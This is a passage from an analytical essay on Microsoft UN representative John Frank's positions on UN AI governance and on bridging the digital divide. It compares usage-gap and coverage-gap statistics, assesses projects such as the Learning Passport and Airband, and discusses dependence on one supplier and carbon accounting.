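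Guterres did not commit very firmly to the AI body. eTrade for all's *Digital Roadmap* sorts his promises by strength. He wrote "I will establish" about a coalition on digital inclusion, but only "I intend to establish" about the AI body. He used the weaker wording for the technology envoy too.

Frank welcomed the envoy but did not mention the AI body. In his interview with USCIB, he praised the Roadmap's multistakeholder approach, which he said Microsoft and USCIB had been advocating for years, and hoped for "ambitious progress" in all eight areas, which by implication included AI. He then described Microsoft's role in the follow-up discussions, where it helped lead the section on digital trust and security as co-champion.

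The omission may not mean much, since Frank was answering a question that listed connectivity, privacy, human rights and cybersecurity. Still, the advisory body would have been a natural example for him to use, because it would have given companies seats beside governments at the UN, which is close to what he seemed to want from "inclusive" governance.

Guterres named a technology envoy in January 2021 but placed him on leave within days. Guterres did not appoint a permanent replacement, the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, until June 2022, after Frank had left.

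Frank returned to the theme of values while he was in New York. According to Microsoft's report of an online event in September 2021, he said everybody had an interest in making "their social values" the framework for their society's development as technology changed it. In Brussels he had spoken of "our social values". The change matters at the UN, whose members disagree about privacy and free speech, though he may have meant nothing by it. Taken literally, the later wording would allow a government that prizes order above privacy to build the surveillance system he had warned about. Frank probably did not intend that, since he also called human rights essential. He did not explain how global rules for AI should deal with such disagreements.

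### The Compact and the Advisory Body

Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact in *Our Common Agenda*, his September 2021 report on reforming global cooperation. Governments would agree on shared principles for digital technology, and AI regulation was one of seven suggested subjects. Frank commented on the report that month, but his comment was about its proposal for a better measure of growth than GDP, according to GZERO Media, a news outlet that ran UN events with Microsoft. His last known UN article, *The WSIS goal involves a shared journey to the last mile* (Frank, 2022), came out on 25 March 2022. It cited the Roadmap in support of multistakeholder work but mentioned neither AI nor the Compact.

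Frank left in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made AI a higher priority for most governments. Guterres launched the AI Advisory Body in October 2023, more than three years after the Roadmap, and member states adopted the Compact in September 2024. There are no known remarks by Frank on either. He could have commented on the proposals while he was in New York, but he left before anyone knew what the body would recommend or what the Compact would contain.

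A year after Frank left, Microsoft (2023) responded to the UN's consultation on the Compact. It asked for recognition of "trusted cross-border data flows" and for more similar regulations across countries, both of which would help a company that sells cloud services worldwide. It devoted one section to regulating AI. The UN had also invited respondents to add a subject of their own, and Microsoft chose multistakeholder approaches to digital cooperation, which Frank had also argued for.

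By May 2023 Guterres had made AI more prominent. In his policy brief, *A Global Digital Compact* (United Nations, 2023), he named AI governance as one of three areas that urgently needed multistakeholder cooperation, along with the digital divide and online safety.

Frank's successor, Sharrock, discussed both the Compact and the Advisory Body in *Microsoft at the 79th session of United Nations General Assembly* in September 2024. He wrote that Microsoft was the only private company to have given its views at every opportunity open to outsiders. This showed commitment, as he intended, but it also supports Gleckman's concern about access, because few companies and even fewer civil society groups can afford to attend everything for 18 months.

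On AI, Sharrock wrote that Microsoft supported "a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks and benefits" and rules that work together across borders. He called the Advisory Body's final report "just a stage in the journey" and did not say which of its recommendations the company supported. He also did not mention that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, had helped to write it as one of the body's 39 members. The others included people from Google, OpenAI, governments, universities and civil society. Members served in a personal capacity, so Crampton did not formally represent Microsoft, but most of the company's critics had no one of their own on the body.

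### Where the UN's work on AI stands

The Advisory Body recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue, and governments agreed to both in the Compact. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI and publish a summary report each year. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, over the objection of the United States.

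The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and people from outside government discuss the panel's findings and their own policies. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. It limited both the panel and the dialogue to non-military uses of AI, which leaves out some of the most dangerous uses.

Neither body can make rules or inspect a company. The panel must not tell governments what to do in its reports, and the Compact that led to both bodies is not binding. In 2019 Frank thought principles without law were inadequate for facial recognition in Europe. By that standard, the UN's measures on AI are still far from adequate, though he never said the UN should write binding rules itself.

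In *A New Agenda for Peace*, his July 2023 policy brief on security, Guterres called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight. The panel and the dialogue do not cover this military use of AI. Guterres could not compel states to agree to a treaty, and from January 2027 any further appeals on AI will have to come from his successor.

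## How did he think technology should serve development and humanitarian work?

Frank said far more in New York about internet access than about AI. He didn't consider a village connected if it had a good signal but nobody there used the internet. He thought governments and funders focused too much on building networks and too little on whether people could afford them, knew how to use them and benefited from using them.

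### Counting users instead of coverage

On 27 April 2021 the General Assembly held its first high-level debate on connectivity. More than 70 countries spoke, and Frank sat on a panel about ending the digital divide by 2030. The next day he concluded in Microsoft's *Human-centered connectivity at the United Nations* that "human usage, not theoretical coverage, needs to be our goal."

Microsoft published a white paper for the debate, with Frank among its seven contributors. Edwards, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the Digital Divide*, define "human-centered connectivity" as a combination of:

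- **access**: affordable connections and devices
- **readiness**: digital literacy and skills
- **applications**: the benefits of basic services, such as education, health care and economic development

In GZERO Media's *Bridging the digital divide starts with broadband around the world*, Frank said that "being connected, it's not enough." For example, a woman who lives near a mobile mast lacks access if she cannot afford a phone, and lacks readiness if she has one but cannot use it. Even if she can use it, she may have little reason to pay for data if her clinic and her children's school offer nothing online.

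The white paper called for this definition to change how people measure progress and spend money. It asked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, to lead work on agreed measures of how widely and equally people use broadband. It also called for skills training in every connectivity project, and for funders to press governments for policy reform and follow "an analysis of needs" instead of government demands. Companies would help identify which technologies suited each community, so a firm with products to sell could influence what counted as a need.

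Microsoft had interests of its own here. The contributors called their approach "technology-agnostic", but they asked governments to make more radio spectrum available without a licence, and Microsoft's rural broadband projects could use that spectrum. They also warned against putting mobile phones first, because people need fixed connections and other devices for school and work. That is a fair point about quality, but mobile networks are the main way people get online, according to ITU (2025), and a phone is usually the cheapest way to start.

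### Where the factor of six came from

Frank's post and the white paper divide the world into people who have broadband and can afford it, people who could connect but cannot afford to, and people with no connection available. Specialists call people who live within coverage but stay offline the "usage gap", and people who live outside coverage the "coverage gap". By Frank's figures, the usage gap was 2.5 to 3.5 times the size of the coverage gap, though in the same post he cited OECD experts who had put it at six times.

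The factor of six probably came from the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. Its *State of Mobile Internet Connectivity Report 2020*, published seven months before Frank's post, gives the same factor. Frank did not name the experts' source, so the link is an inference.

| | Frank's post, April 2021 | GSMA, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 2.5–3 billion, connected and able to pay | 3.8 billion, using mobile internet |
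| Covered but not online | 2.5–3.5 billion, unable to pay | 3.4 billion, for any reason |
| Not covered | about 1 billion | just under 600 million |
| Total | 6–7.5 billion | about 7.8 billion |
| Usage gap divided by coverage gap | 2.5–3.5 | about 6 |

The usage gaps are about the same size, since 3.4 billion falls within Frank's range. The ratios differ mostly because of the number of people without coverage. Dividing 3.4 billion by 1 billion gives 3.4, while dividing it by just under 600 million gives about six. GSMA counted anyone within reach of mobile broadband as covered. Frank did not define "broadband" and may have meant a stricter standard. His groups also add up to fewer people than were alive at the time, so he was working with rough estimates.

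He should have reconciled the two ratios or dropped one, but both support his conclusion that far more offline people were within reach of a network than beyond it. The OECD drew the same conclusion in a 2021 report. According to Rural 21, it called for the focus to shift to closing the usage gap.

Frank's figures are weaker on why people stay offline, because they attribute the whole usage gap to cost. ITU found that the reasons people give most consistently are that they don't need the internet, lack the skills or find the service too expensive. The OECD report ranked digital literacy first in developing countries, while GSMA (2026) ranked handset prices first and skills second. Frank's definition of connectivity fits these findings better than his figures do, since it includes skills and useful services as well as price.

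### What became of the 2030 goal?

In a 2020 report for the G20, ITU set a goal of universal, affordable broadband by 2030, according to ITU (2025). Frank and Brad Smith then signed Web Foundation's *Leave No One Behind* (2021), a joint statement that called for closing the digital divide by 2030. Other signatories included the head of the UN Development Programme, several NGOs, and executives from Facebook and Amazon.

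The world will probably miss the goal of universal internet use by 2030. In November 2026, ITU estimated that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the population, were using the internet, up from 74% a year earlier, while two billion were offline. ITU's target for universal use is 95%, and reaching it by 2030 would require an increase of almost five percentage points a year. At the latest rate of two points a year, the figure in 2030 would be about 84%. In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income ones. ITU has estimated that connecting everyone meaningfully by 2030 would cost $2.6–2.8 trillion.

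The gap in internet access between men and women has narrowed. Frank cited an index in which men were 14% more likely than women to have access. In ITU's 2026 figures, 79% of men and 74% of women are online, so men are about 7% more likely to be online, although the two sources may not be directly comparable.

Far more people have network coverage than use the internet. About 97% of people now live within reach of at least a 3G network, which leaves roughly 250 million who do not. Even if all of those are offline, about 1.75 billion others are offline despite having coverage, or seven for every person without it. The mobile industry's ratio is higher, having risen to seven in GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity Report 2021* (2021) and to almost ten in GSMA's *MWC26 Barcelona opens with call to complete 5G, rise to AI challenges* (2026).

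Since the 2020 report, GSMA's usage gap has fallen from 3.4 billion to 3.1 billion people, while its coverage gap has roughly halved, to about 300 million. The ratio of the usage gap to the coverage gap rose even though both shrank, because the coverage gap shrank faster. This supports Frank's view that extending networks would not be enough.

Price remains a serious obstacle. GSMA reported that at the end of 2025, a basic internet-enabled handset cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of their average monthly income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. It expects handsets to become less affordable because demand for AI infrastructure has pushed up the price of memory chips. Microsoft is adding to that demand as a major builder of AI data centres, which helps raise a cost that Frank wanted to bring down.

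Frank and his colleagues got much of the measurement they asked for, though their request may not have contributed to the change. ITU now tracks affordability, devices, skills and safety as well as coverage, but data on skills are still scarce.

### The projects he cited

Frank illustrated his case with several Microsoft projects. He usually spoke of "data science" or "big data", and he did not mention AI when describing the four projects below. Data science can include machine learning, a form of AI, but it also covers ordinary statistics, so the term does not show whether a project used AI. The white paper mentions AI once, as a technology that could help connect communities if people had the right expertise and safeguards.

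The best-documented project is the Learning Passport, an online school platform that UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, launched with Microsoft and the University of Cambridge in 2018. Frank told USCIB that it began as a way to teach refugee and displaced children and expanded rapidly when the pandemic closed schools. It runs on Microsoft's Community Training product and also works offline (UNICEF, 2025). By the end of 2025, it was active in 51 countries and had reached 12.5 million learners and educators, who had completed 7.5 million courses, according to UNICEF's *2025 Annual Report*.

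Those totals measure use, as Frank wanted, but not whether children learned more. *Addressing the learning crisis in Sierra Leone* (Carnelli, Dewan and Williams, 2023) reports some early evidence from a 2022 pilot in which 20 schools used the platform to prepare pupils for national exams. Staff turned ten years of past papers into practice tests that gave pupils immediate scores and feedback. Pupils who took several tests over two weeks improved significantly, but few had comparable results. The final test also reused questions from the first in a different order, so some pupils may have remembered them.

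The pilot also shows why readiness matters. The schools already had computer rooms and someone to run them, but pupils struggled because they were used to phones. Power and internet cuts interrupted the tests. The researchers concluded that teachers and facilitators mattered most, with or without technology.

The evidence from Mexico is stronger. UNICEF Innocenti's *Navigating Digital Learning Mexico* found that scores improved over time but called for more research into the reasons. According to UNICEF, a 2025 randomized controlled trial in Mexico, the programme's first, found statistically significant learning gains. Random assignment makes it much less likely that better schools or keener pupils explain the result. But UNICEF runs the programme, so an independent trial in another country would be a useful check.

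Frank told USCIB that Rights View, a tool for the UN human rights office, let staff monitor human rights developments worldwide, but he gave no results and did not explain how it analysed information. The obvious test would be whether it helped staff notice abuses sooner and act on them.

Frank was similarly general about Microsoft's work with the World Health Organization (WHO). He said that since March 2020 the two had been developing "big data solutions" to strengthen the WHO's scientific capacity during the pandemic and afterwards. He was probably referring to the work behind the World Health Data Hub. Like Frank, Microsoft was mostly describing plans when it called this partnership, in 2021, a future centre for disease surveillance and sharing knowledge.

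Airband, Microsoft's broadband programme, works with local internet providers. Frank visited one of its early demonstration projects, Mawingu in Kenya, which sent internet signals over unused television frequencies. In a 2020 post, he called the technology "proven" and said local companies were ready to expand it but needed finance, which his team was trying to help them get. He also cited AirJaldi, a provider that worked with Microsoft in rural India.

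Airband does not fit Frank's own measure of success very well, because Microsoft's target of 40 million people counted those who gained internet access, whether or not they used it. Frank's post did announce that Microsoft would fund research with the Alliance for Affordable Internet into affordability in several Airband countries. That is closer to the right question, although Microsoft would be paying for research on places where it had its own programme.

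### Dependence on one supplier

Digital Watch's concern about the UN's growing reliance on Big Tech also applies to these projects. The Learning Passport's platform, for example, is a Microsoft product, and in Kosovo the local version was combined with Office 365 and Teams, according to a UNICEF case study. Changing supplier becomes expensive once teachers have learned one company's tools and a ministry has put its lessons on them.

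UNICEF states that it does not endorse any company's products, and it has brought in other partners, including Sony and the shipping company Hapag-Lloyd. These partners make the programme less dependent on Microsoft's money, but it still relies on Microsoft's software. A better reply is that UN agencies need working systems, that building their own would also cost money and take time, and that children in refugee camps benefit from being able to study regardless of who supplied the platform.

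The data these tools hold can also put people at risk. Each Learning Passport user has a personal learning record that can follow them across borders, according to UNICEF's *About the Learning Passport*. This record is valuable to a refugee who has lost her school certificates, but it could endanger her if it revealed her whereabouts to a government she had fled. Information about human rights abuses can be even more sensitive, because a leak could expose victims and witnesses.

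Frank did not discuss either problem in his post or the USCIB interview. The white paper says that services must respect privacy, but it proposes no specific protection for data that UN agencies hold. Its "technology-agnostic" principle would help with dependence if agencies applied it to software as well as networks. They could insist on being able to move their lessons and records to another supplier. Frank asked for this neutrality in broadband, where Microsoft mostly worked through other companies, but not in the software that Microsoft itself supplied.

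### Counting pollution

In his September 2021 comment on *Our Common Agenda*, Frank also supported a measure of economic growth that takes more account of the cost of pollution than gross domestic product (GDP) does. GDP adds up the value of what a country produces, so it includes a coal plant's electricity but doesn't subtract the damage caused by the plant's smoke.

His remarks appear in GZERO Media's *GDP should reflect cost of polluting planet, says Microsoft's John Frank*, part of the Global Stage series. Microsoft sponsors the series, so this was a friendly setting for him.

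Frank also called for a common international standard for measuring carbon and "a ledger system" that companies could use along their supply chains. A laptop maker, for example, could take the carbon figure for a chip from its supplier, add its own emissions and pass the total to the buyer. Frank feared that the world was emitting much more carbon than people thought.

Microsoft needed such figures itself. It had promised to be carbon negative by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon than it emitted, including the emissions of its suppliers and customers. It cannot show that it has kept the promise without reliable data from them.

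To correct GDP, statisticians would also need a price for the damage each tonne of carbon does, because the ledger would record tonnes and GDP is measured in money. Frank did not propose a price or say who should check the companies' entries.
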